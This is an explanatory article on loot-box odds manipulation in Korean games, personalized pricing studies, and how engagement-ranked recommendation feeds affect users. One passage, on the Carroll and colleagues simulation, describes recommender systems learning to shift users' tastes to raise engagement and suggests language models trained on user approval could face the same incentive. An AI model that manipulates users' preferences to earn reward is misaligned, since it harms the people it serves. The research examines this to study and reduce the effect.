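It is hard to know how much of this was deliberate, though players lose the same amount either way. Com2uS blamed a "work error", which is plausible for a problem that lasted weeks, since loading the wrong table would be enough to cause it. Gravity's seven years of false odds are harder to explain as a single error, but even those could have begun as a mistake that nobody checked.

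All four companies corrected the odds themselves and refunded buyers, and the KFTC fined each of them only 2.5 million won, about $1,750. Gravity's false odds ended on 20 March 2024 and Wemade's on 29 March, close to 22 March, when a Korean law requiring companies to publish loot-box odds took effect. The law probably prompted both companies to compare their published odds with the odds their servers were using.

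### Odds that depended on the player's past

Webzen's mobile game *MU Archangel* used a floor rule, a hidden rule that makes a prize impossible to win until the player has paid for a set number of draws. The game displayed a chance above zero from the first draw. But for three of its products, the real chance of winning the key items was zero for roughly the first 50 to 150 draws, depending on the item, and then rose sharply, according to MLex's *South Korea's Webzen sanctioned for deceptive loot-box odds in MU Archangel* (2025).

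If a box displays a 1 percent chance but has a floor of 100 draws, a player who buys 60 draws would expect about a 45 percent chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), but the real chance is zero. The odds rise after the floor, so a player who keeps paying may do as well as the displayed odds imply, or better. The floor therefore works against people who stop early, such as those who set themselves a budget. It can also leave the average across all draws close to the published figure, so someone who checks only the average could miss it.

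The false odds ran from June 2020 to March 2024 and brought Webzen 6.7 billion won in revenue, according to The Korea Times' *Webzen slapped $107,000 fine for misleading probability of in-game items*. It is unclear what first exposed the rule, but the practice ended the month the disclosure law took effect. Webzen's refunds reached fewer than 5 percent of the roughly 20,000 affected players. The KFTC cited this low share when it fined Webzen 158 million won, far more than it had fined the four companies with wider refunds.

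KOG came closer to adapting the odds against particular customers in its online game *GrandChase Classic*. Between August 2022 and February 2023, it sold scrolls that gave players a chance to win equipment, and told them that every draw had the same odds. But players collected hidden points and could not win until they had enough. The Asia Business Daily's *'Zero Winning Probability Until 3rd Draw'* reports that the chance was zero for the first three draws and then rose with each draw.

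The rule was stricter for players who had won before. Someone who already owned nine pieces of equipment from earlier draws had no chance of winning in the first nine draws, and after that their odds rose more slowly. A newcomer could win from the fourth draw, although both players had paid the same price and read the same published odds. The player who had won before therefore had worse odds than both the newcomer's and the published ones.

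Some buyers complained, and the KFTC fined KOG 36 million won, or 1.2 percent of the roughly 3 billion won of scrolls it had sold. The equivalent figure for Webzen was 2.4 percent. Fines of this size are a weak deterrent to a company that expects to earn more than the fine from false odds, especially since it may not be caught.

### Odds fitted to a player's profile

None of the KFTC's findings against these seven companies involved odds set according to a player's profile. KOG's rule counted a player's draws and possessions, and there is no sign that it estimated how much the player would pay. Activision's matchmaking patent used a player's profile to choose opponents, not to set the odds of a draw.

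*Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) mentions unconfirmed claims that companies give sponsored streamers, who broadcast their play online, better odds during promotions. If the claims are true, viewers would be judging a loot box by draws made at odds that aren't available to them.

Fitting odds to a profile would not be technically difficult. The online retailer described earlier chose one of five discounts for each customer every day, and a game company could choose among five weight tables in the same way. Korea's Game Rating and Administration Committee (GRAC), which monitors whether companies publish their odds, already advises companies to show each player their current probability when odds depend on the individual, according to Yoon & Yang's *GRAC Steps Up Enforcement Against Overseas Game Companies* (2026), a law firm's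 summary of a July 2026 briefing. Players can then decide whether a draw is worth its price, but someone who sees 0.5 percent still doesn't know that another player sees 2 percent.

### Pity rules and grouped odds

A company can also mislead players without publishing false numbers. One way is through pity rules, which raise the odds or guarantee a prize after a run of failures. These rules protect players from the worst luck, but they make "the odds" harder to define.

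Suppose a draw has a 1 percent chance of a prize and a player who fails 99 times is certain to win on the next draw. The average number of draws needed is

(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 63.4

so players who always continue until they win get a prize on about 1.58 percent of draws. A company could publish 1.58 percent as an accurate average. Someone who planned to buy ten draws would take that to mean a 14.7 percent chance of winning, when a new player's chance is really 9.6 percent. The average includes the guaranteed wins, which go only to people who have paid for 99 failures.

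A pity rule also gives players a sound reason to keep paying. In an ordinary lottery, past failures don't bring a win any closer. Here, a player who has failed 60 times needs about 33 more draws on average, compared with 63 at the start. A player who stops loses that progress, unless the game saves it for later.

The GrandChase points system similarly started with low odds and raised them later. A pity rule with a starting chance of zero is a floor rule. KOG's version was deceptive because the company told players the odds were fixed. When odds change according to a set rule, such as rising after ten failures in a row, GRAC advises companies to publish that rule.

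Companies can also publish odds for a whole group of items, called a tier, without giving the odds of each item. The shooter *Apex Legends* displays a 24.8 percent chance that a pack contains at least one item that is "epic or better" and a 7.4 percent chance that it contains a "legendary" one. Players have to subtract to learn that the best item in a pack is epic 17.4 percent of the time, and they can't work out the chance of any particular legendary item from these figures.

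Publishing odds only by tier can hide the odds of each item. If a tier has a 5 percent chance and contains ten items, a player might assume that each comes up once in 200 draws. The company could give nine items a weight of 11 and the most wanted one a weight of 1, so that it comes up once in 2,000 draws. The published 5 percent would still be correct. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues report a suspicion of this kind about the player packs in *EA Sports FC*, the successor to FIFA. GRAC treats publishing odds only by tier as a violation in Korea.

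Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues tested how such presentation affects buyers in an online experiment with 802 participants. Some acted as sellers and others as buyers of simple lotteries. One example paid nothing 70 percent of the time, 10 coins 29 percent of the time and a jackpot of 120 coins 1 percent of the time, so it was worth 4.1 coins on average. Depending on the version of the experiment, sellers could choose between this plain description and two others:

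- The grouped version stated a 30 percent chance of "either 10 coins or 120 coins", much as games do with tiers.
- The selective version kept the exact odds but added the five best results from 400 random draws. With a 1 percent jackpot, about four of those 400 draws would be jackpots, so the sample was usually full of them. Games do something similar when they announce other players' rare wins and leave out the ordinary results.

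More than 80 percent of sellers chose a misleading presentation when one was available. When sellers could combine two misleading presentations, doing so was the most common choice. Buyers were willing to pay up to six times the lottery's average payout because they overestimated their chance of winning the jackpot. Sellers expected this and raised their prices.

The lotteries had no artwork, characters or rival players, so the presentation clearly caused the overpayment, but the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real game. Buyers overpaid in the selective version even though they could read the exact odds and the experimenters had told them how the five results were picked.

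## How are prices fitted to the person?

Personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means setting a price from data about the individual buyer, much as a game could set its odds from data about the player. Economists have published a full method for this, and one company has tried it on real customers.

### The calculation

The seller needs to know how likely a particular person is to buy at each price. It can find out in three steps:

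1. Quote different prices to many people at random and record who buys.
2. Fit a model that predicts the chance of a sale from the price and from what the seller knows about the buyer.
3. When a new buyer arrives, work out the expected profit at each possible price and quote the price with the highest result.

The expected profit is the margin times the chance of a sale:

expected profit = (*p* − *c*) × *P*(buy | *p*, *x*)

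Here *p* is the price, *c* is the cost of supplying one more unit and *x* is the data about this buyer. A higher price increases the margin but reduces the chance of a sale.

The random prices matter because ordinary sales records can mislead. A shop that charges more in busy weeks will record high prices and high sales together, and a model fitted to those records could wrongly predict that high prices don't deter buyers.

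Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, applied this method at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay a monthly fee to find job applicants. In August and September 2015 the site quoted one of ten prices at random to 7,867 small employers who had reached its payment page. Serving one more employer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the margin is practically the whole price. Six of the ten prices show how the calculation works:

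| Monthly price | Share who subscribed | Price × share |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | $7 |
| $99 (the usual price) | 24% | $24 |
| $199 | 18% | $36 |
| $249 | 17% | $42 |
| $299 | 13% | $39 |
| $399 | 11% | $44 |

ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little for its own good. To go from one better price to a price for each employer, Dubé and Misra used the answers that employers give when they register, such as their state, the type of job and the benefits on offer. These answers became 133 yes-or-no variables in the model

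*P*(buy | *p*, *x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)*p*))

where *a*(*x*) measures how much employers with these answers want the service and *b*(*x*) how strongly the price deters them. An employer with a large *a* and a small *b* gets a high price. Jobs with more benefits, such as medical insurance, tended to bring higher quotes.

An employer would have had trouble noticing personalized prices, because ZipRecruiter did not post its prices publicly and visitors had to complete the registration to get a quote. Dubé and Misra point out that this also made it hard to use software to collect prices for many different profiles.

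### Who pays more, and who gets in

Suppose an item costs a seller $2 to supply, and two buyers, Maya and Leo, will each pay up to what it is worth to them. How personalized pricing affects them depends on how much those two amounts differ.

| | Maya $10, Leo $7 | Maya $10, Leo $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if both face Maya's value as the price | $8 (only Maya buys) | $8 (only Maya buys) |
| Profit if both face Leo's value as the price | $10 (both buy) | $6 (both buy) |
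| Best common price | $7 | $10 |
| Personal prices | $10 and $7 | $10 and just under $5 |
| Profit with personal prices | $13 | Just under $11 |
| What changes for the buyers | Maya pays $3 more | Leo can now buy |

When Leo values the item at $7, personalized pricing makes Maya pay the seller $3 more. When he values it at $5, Maya pays the same $10 as before and Leo gets an item he would otherwise have gone without, though he gains only a few cents.

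In the second case, personalization doesn't raise Maya's price, because a seller who had to quote one price would also have charged her $10. Yet she pays about twice as much as Leo, which looks worse than the $3 gap in the first case. Their receipts alone can't show whether personalization raised her price, because neither shows what single price the seller would have chosen.

Sellers have only rough estimates of what people will pay, which can leave buyers better off than if sellers had either no data or perfect data. Dubé and Misra illustrate this with six buyers who value an item at $1, $2 and so on up to $6, when supplying it costs almost nothing. The seller's best single price is $4, which gives the buyers a total *consumer surplus* (the most they would have paid minus what they did pay) of $3. A seller who knew every value exactly would charge each buyer that amount and leave no surplus.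 If the seller can only sort them into the $1 buyer, the $2 and $3 buyers, and the rest, it charges the three groups $1, $2 and $4 respectively. All six then buy, and their total surplus rises to $4.

### Personal prices in disguise

A seller can charge Maya and Leo different amounts while showing them the same listed price. If Maya values an item at $10 and Leo values it at $7, the seller can list it at $10 and send Leo a $3 coupon. It can also list the item at $7 and add a $3 delivery fee, which it waives for Leo. Either way, Maya pays $10 and Leo pays $7.

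Sellers often send personal prices as discounts by email or app to avoid a backlash, according to *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024). EPIC's *Surveillance Pricing*, an overview by a US privacy group, describes a version in which the seller raises the list price and then gives discounts to the customers it might otherwise lose. Loyalty programmes suit this well because they record which products a customer buys regardless of price. A customer who gets no coupon sees only the list price, with no sign that others are paying less.

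The order of search results can have a similar effect. The FTC (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping app that classes someone as a new parent and shows them more expensive baby thermometers on the first page. Each thermometer costs the same for everyone, so comparing prices item by item would not reveal the targeting.

Rhodes and Zhou also mention "sticky targeting", in which a seller chooses a price to suit one buyer and then briefly charges it to everyone. Two people who compared prices at the same moment would see the same price, even though the seller had chosen it for one of them.

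### Do buyers gain or lose overall?

ZipRecruiter tested the personal prices in October and November 2015 on a new set of small employers. About a quarter saw the old price of $99, another quarter saw $249, and the rest saw a personal price of up to $499. Revenue per employer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. Raising the common price from $99 to $249 thus increased revenue per employer by 67 percent, much more than the further 10 percent gained from personal prices. With this many employers, that 10 percent difference falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.069).

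Consumer Reports quoted two figures from an earlier version of the work, a 55 percent rise in profits and the 63 percent of employers who would "pay less." In the published paper, the model predicts the 55 percent rise from raising the price for everyone from $99 to $327, the most profitable single price. Personal prices add 19 percent to that. The 63 percent of employers would pay less than $327, but every personal price in the model was above the $99 that ZipRecruiter was charging at the time.

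Dubé and Misra use $327 as the baseline because they expect a company to discover its most profitable price eventually. Compared with that baseline, personal prices cut total consumer surplus by 25 percent. Most employers gain, but a minority lose so much that the total falls. Some of the model's prices exceeded $1,000, and the highest was $6,292. About a quarter were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so the predictions of how those employers would react were guesses. ZipRecruiter's managers insisted on the $499 cap, partly to avoid angering customers. With the cap, the loss of surplus is 2 percent compared with the $327 baseline, and 11 percent compared with the $249 that ZipRecruiter later charged.

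The employers who lost typically had about 20 employees, compared with 10 for those who gained. Someone who cares more about small firms than about the total could therefore prefer the personal prices. But these "consumers" are businesses buying a recruiting service from a site whose managers expected no competitive response, so the percentages are weak evidence about people buying groceries.

*Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Liftago, a ride-hailing app in Prague where nearby drivers bid for each trip and the rider picks an offer. A rider who repeatedly pays extra for a taxi that comes sooner reveals how much waiting matters to them. The data cover 1.9 million requests by 114,000 riders between 2016 and 2018, according to *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, a summary by the same economists in Microeconomic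 Insights.

Liftago did not personalize its prices. Buchholz and colleagues simulated what would happen if it did, using evening trips on the app's most common route:

| Simulated change | Rider surplus | Platform profit | Driver profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From drivers' bids to prices set by the platform, the same for all riders | −33% | +181% | −76% |
| From those prices to personal ones | −2% | +8% | +13% |

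Here too, most riders (62.5 percent) gain from the second change, but riders as a group lose slightly. Surplus nearly triples for the riders most sensitive to price and waiting, while the least sensitive lose about half of theirs. Again, most of the harm comes from the seller's power to set prices at all. Buchholz and colleagues also simulated a menu that charges everyone more for a faster pickup and uses no personal data. It raised rider surplus by almost 2 percent compared with uniform prices, but captured only a small part of the profit from full personalization.

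Both studies look at a single seller. With competition, the result can turn around. Rhodes and Zhou worked out the theory for any number of sellers who know exactly what each buyer would pay for each product. A buyer's favourite seller then has to beat only the next-best offer, and rivals will go as low as their costs. So the buyer pays

price = cost + (value of favourite product − value of next-best product)

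as long as the next-best product is worth more to the buyer than it costs to make. Suppose Maya values one seller's item at $10 and a rival's at $8, and both cost $2 to supply. The rival would go down to $2, which would leave her with a gain of $6, so her favourite seller can charge at most $4. If the rival's item is worth only $1 to her, the favourite can charge the full $10. A ride-hailing company that can see that a rider has no rival app, as in the FTC's hypothetical case, would be in this second position.

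In this theory, whether personal prices help buyers overall depends largely on how many people would not buy at the common price. If everyone would buy at that price, personal prices make sellers compete for each customer, which lowers profits and raises total consumer surplus. If many people would not, personal prices can have the opposite effect. In simulations with two sellers, buyers as a group start to lose once the common price excludes between 18 and 29 percent of them, depending on how their valuations of the product are distributed. Buyers can do worst when only some sellers have the data. Rhodes and Zhou think it may then help to make those sellers share the data or to stop them from personalizing prices.

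In theory, when sellers compete, a personalized price depends on how strongly the buyer prefers one product to another. A rich person who likes both equally would get a low price, and a poorer person who needs one particular product would pay more. This complicates the common defence, made by the technology industry association CCIA, that personalized pricing mostly means discounts for price-sensitive customers, who often have lower incomes. The defence does fit the smaller employers at ZipRecruiter.

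### What companies are known to do

Dubé and Misra wrote that the extent of personalized pricing in practice was unknown. The public evidence is still limited. It is strongest for discounts, where Uber and the online retailer described earlier both use personal data. ZipRecruiter's three-week test is one of the few documented cases of a company setting the price itself from an individual's data. Instacart says its grocery prices varied at random.

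The FTC staff's January 2025 findings are the best-known official source. They draw on documents from six of the eight companies that received the agency's orders in 2024: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, and the software firms Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS. These intermediaries had at least 250 clients in total, including grocers, clothing shops, car-rental companies, online casinos and sports-betting firms.

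Some of the tools set prices for whole groups of shops. Others can build a profile of one person from their purchases, location, mouse movements and how far they scroll down a page, then use it to select promotions or rank products. Several companies that sell the tools said they raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent, and several said they raised margins by 1 to 4 percent. These figures don't separate the effect of personal prices from that of better pricing in general.

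The staff's most striking examples, including the thermometers, were hypothetical. Ferguson (2025), *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, by one of two commissioners who voted against publication, objected that the summaries offered "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". That criticism is fair about the effect on prices, because the documents show that companies sell tools for targeting individuals but not how often a client used one to charge somebody more. Some of the intermediaries also disputed that their tools set individual prices.

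Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, takes a much stronger view. In Hepner (2026), *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner*, he told a US Senate subcommittee that surveillance pricing is "near-ubiquitous" in consumer retail, particularly online. But he identified only two noteworthy consumer-protection cases against it, and both settled before a court ruled on the merits.

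According to Legal Reader, prosecutors in San Diego opened an investigation into the retailer Target after seeing a report by KARE 11, a Minnesota television station, that prices in Target's app changed with the shopper's location. District attorneys from several California counties then sued, alleging that the app's prices changed depending on whether the customer was inside or outside a store, according to *Alameda County District Attorney Announces Settlement with Target to Resolve Overcharges*. Hepner says that some items cost $100 more near a store, and that the higher price reflected a prediction that a shopper who had already arrived was less likely to go elsewhere.

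In the 2022 settlement, Target paid $5 million and admitted no guilt. It also had to stop using location to change prices in its app or on its website as a customer approached a store, and had to audit its prices weekly, 13News Now reports. The alleged pricing depended on where the shopper stood. Two people in the same aisle could have seen the same price, so the case is not evidence that Target priced from personal profiles. The practice was unusually easy to expose because anyone could check the app in the car park and again in the shop.

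The other case, from 2015, is closer to personalized pricing. Customers of Farmers Insurance in California alleged that the company had used predictive software to find people who would tolerate higher premiums, and had charged them more. Insurance is unusual, though, because California already required premiums to reflect the risk of a claim, which is unrelated to a customer's tolerance for high prices.

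Delta Air Lines denies personalizing its fares. *Delta Air assures US lawmakers it will not personalize fares using AI* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the airline planned to use software from Fetcherr, an AI pricing company, on 20 percent of its domestic network by the end of 2025. In July 2025, three Democratic senators accused Delta of moving toward fares that would rise to each customer's "pain point". Peter Carter, Delta's chief external affairs officer, replied that the airline has never used, is not testing and does not plan any product that sets individual fares from personal data, according to Travel Weekly's *Delta responds to AI pricing controversy*. By Delta's account, the AI only helps with dynamic pricing.

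Carter's denial covers the past, the present and the airline's plans, and a false statement to senators would be risky. But outsiders have only Delta's word for it. In a November 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. Chuy Garcia (2025), a group of House members complained that Delta had answered none of the senators' substantive questions. No public evidence shows that two Delta passengers have received different fares because of their personal data.

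There is even less evidence that ride-hailing apps charge more when a phone's battery is low. The claim goes back to a 2016 interview on the US radio network NPR with M. Keith Chen, who worked at Uber at the time. Chen said that riders with little battery left were more willing to accept surge prices, the higher fares at busy times, but that Uber did not use this to set fares. So Uber knew of a pattern it could have exploited, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that it did.

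In 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Dernière Heure* compared Uber quotes for the same trip in Brussels on two iPhones. The phone with 84 percent battery showed €16.60 and the one with 12 percent showed €17.56. Uber again denied that battery level affects its fares, and the claim remains unconfirmed. The 6 percent gap could easily be noise or a change in demand. To test the battery explanation, the newspaper would have had to swap the charge levels between the phones and repeat the comparison many times.

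## When do recommendation feeds work against their users?

A recommendation feed is the stream of posts or videos that an app picks for each of its users. Most feeds are free, so one that works against its users wastes their time or disturbs their peace of mind rather than overcharging them, as a personalized price can. Feeds are often openly personalized, and TikTok even calls its main feed "For You". But users can't see the goal the operator has set or how each post scores against it.

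### How a feed ranks posts

People on X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. After removing illegal material and picking a set of candidate posts, a feed usually works like this:

1. Predict how likely the user is to take each possible action on each candidate, such as clicking, watching to the end, replying or returning to the app later.
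2. Multiply each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and add up the results.
3. Sort the posts by this score and show the highest first, with advertisements in between.
4. Record what the user does, and retrain the predictions on it.

With only two actions, the score would be

score = *w*(like) × *P*(like) + *w*(reply) × *P*(reply)

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In ranking posts, X, as Twitter is now called, has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

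Suppose a recommendation system gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27, and is choosing between two posts for a user called Rosa. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's hiking photos, which Rosa would be glad to see | 20% | 0.5% | 0.20 + 0.135 = 0.335 |
| A stranger's insult to people who vote as she does, which she would regret reading | 2% | 3% | 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83 |

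Rosa is ten times as likely to like the photos, but the feed ranks the insult first. If she answers it, the retrained system may put her chance of replying to the next such post at 4 percent, which raises the score to 1.10. The formula gives the same weight to a reply she enjoyed writing and one she regrets.

### Reacting to a post and wanting it

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave people tweets they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users and had them install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. For comparison, they took the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed (a reverse-chronological feed). Participants went through both sets in random order, rated the feelings each tweet expressed and caused, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

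The table gives the engagement feed's difference from the chronological feed in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
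| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranked feed served its users slightly better overall than a chronological feed, but worse on politics. A user could fairly complain that it kept showing them political tweets they didn't want, even though people preferred the ranked feed as a whole.

The study covers one fortnight and the top ten tweets, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users in general. People also tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has already shown them, so after a few years the ranking has partly shaped the chronological feed that the study uses as its baseline.

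Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. They labelled the posts by which of 19 basic values they expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values each user claimed to hold. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30). But the values that the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15), and it was more negative for Democrats than for Republicans.

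Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that fitted the user's values. This was much less true of replies, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that didn't fit their values. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded engagement, but one hypothesis is that their heavy weight could still have pulled the ranking toward posts that people argue with, as in Rosa's case. The records of individual engagement covered 149 people and 961 actions, so they can't have included many replies. In an interview with 404 Media, Ziv Epstein also stressed that the study was observational (Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*).

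X may have changed the ranking since. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, has said that X now recommends about a tenth as much of this material, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026), which relays an Engadget report. X had not formally responded at that point.

### The case for trusting engagement

Engagement still carries a lot of information about what people value. Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their survey answers, which can predict behavior badly and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. In Twitter's internal randomized tests, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Later studies also weakened the common belief that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme channels, finding that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links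 from other sites.

Both critics and defenders of algorithmic feeds can cite public opinion. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds by 46 to 26 percent, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic ones by 44 to 38. Perhaps people who get good recommendations use the apps more, or perhaps people who dislike the ranking have already cut back, which would leave a satisfied minority to generate most of the engagement data.

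However, as with EA's puzzle game, more time spent doesn't show that users are better off. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking can make users more likely to stay. This suggests that surveys capture something users value that clicks and viewing time miss.

The company could predict how likely Rosa would be to say she wants more posts of each kind. If the prediction is 70 percent for the photos and 10 percent for the insult, and this answer gets the same weight as a like, the photos score 1.035 and the insult scores 0.93, so the photos go first. This is difficult to predict in practice because people answer surveys far less often than they click.

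Ranking a feed by what users say they want also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each participant's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. With only 20 tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from political opponents. Still, a feed that does what its user asks could make that user more one-sided, which may be bad for politics even though the system isn't working against the user.

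### Changing what people want

A feed can also increase watch time by changing its user's tastes. Suppose Rosa watches cooking videos for five minutes a visit and celebrity gossip for only two, but after three visits of gossip she would get used to it and watch for eight minutes each time. A system that maximizes the minutes of the next visit always picks cooking, which yields 50 minutes over ten visits. One that maximizes the ten-visit total picks gossip, which yields 3 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 62 minutes. But if we value each visit by her original tastes, ten visits of gossip are worth only 20 minutes to her, compared with 50 for cooking.

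The incentive comes from how long a period the system counts its reward over. It resembles the discount policy that earned more by letting customers forget good offers, but here the user's preferences change, and so does the standard the user would judge the feed by.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied how a recommender system can shift its users' tastes, using only simulated users. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. At every step the system offered a selection of items, the user picked one, and the user's tastes could drift toward whatever they expected the system to keep offering. Users chose more predictably in some regions of the circle, so a system could get more engagement by moving them there.

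Carroll and colleagues studied two recommendation systems, one that maximized engagement at the current step and one that maximized total engagement over the whole sequence. They scored the items people picked by those people's tastes at the time, by the tastes they had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| System | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
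|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded step by step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded over the whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Same, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second system got the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by people's initial tastes. A company that looked only at engagement would think it the best of the three. The step-by-step system also changed people's tastes, but less, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

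Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight. With the penalty, engagement is about 30 percent lower than the second system's, which would probably matter to a company that sells advertising, but only 8 percent lower than the step-by-step system's.

The simulation shows that such a system can learn to shift users' tastes when doing so increases its reward, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed it to meet that condition. They say that nobody had yet measured how often harmful shifts happen in practice. But companies already use the long-horizon method, and they cite work by YouTube and Meta. The incentive could arise wherever a system's reward depends on people's later reactions, including in language models that companies train on user approval.

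It is also hard to know what a user's tastes would have been without the feed. A feed that leads someone to love jazz has also shifted their preferences, though they are probably glad of it. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender, and accept that this would flag some harmless changes. Their method of predicting shifts before launch relies on records of what people were offered and chose, which platforms have but outsiders mostly lack.

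### Experiments on real feeds

To find out what a ranking does to people, researchers have to change it and wait. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this with a browser extension that intercepted the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 US users on desktop computers. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A lottery gave each person either the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives:

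- Two moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets.
- One replaced political posts with posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable.
- One brought in posts that went against party stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.

Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The index that Stray and colleagues chose in advance fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is small. They found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence.

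Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Evidently, X's own ranking did not maximize the time these people spent on the site. A platform's feed can therefore be more divisive than even its commercial interests require.

Users reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds (−0.038 standard deviations), mostly because of the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes. The version that moved outrage lower in the feed reduced polarization without a significant drop in reported experience. Polarization is mainly a harm to society, and it is a poor measure of whether a feed works against its user, because some changes that reduced it made the feed a little less pleasant.

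Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at users' feelings in an earlier experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a later version of which appeared in *Science*. They re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 people during a ten-day study. Over the last seven days, some participants saw 91 percent fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes than their control group did, and ended up about 2 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. Another group saw more of these posts and became about 2.5 points colder.

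In a short survey shown in the feed, people who saw fewer of these posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, but the difference was no longer significant in a survey after the experiment. Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent, so a company that watched only those figures could have missed that its users were angrier. The users could have missed it too, since 74 percent of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience. That figure includes the control groups, whose feeds kept their original order, but the participants who did suspect something guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

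Stray and colleagues describe other experiments, run with Meta, in which researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarization. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and also found no change in polarization, though their results on political opinions were mixed.

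These null results are good evidence that switching one person to a chronological feed won't soon change their politics. They are weaker evidence about the effects of ranking everyone's posts for years. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. An experiment on individual users can't detect this, because the treated and untreated groups both see posts written for the existing system. Stray and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study.

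### The European Commission and TikTok

The most direct official challenge to engagement ranking is the European Commission's case against TikTok. The case is based on the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026, which are described in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026).

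The February findings concerned addictive design, including autoplay, personalized recommendations and infinite scroll, which loads new videos endlessly. The Commission found that the constant reward of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this picture of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. Findings on the protection of minors followed in July.

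The third set, announced on 6 November in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerns "rabbit holes". The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more the feed recommends similar ones. The Commission considers this harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that two earlier Amnesty International studies described children being drawn into depressive content. The ranking formula helps explain this, because a system that rewards viewing time will score a video about loneliness the same whether a person watches it to the end because they are lonely or because they enjoy it.

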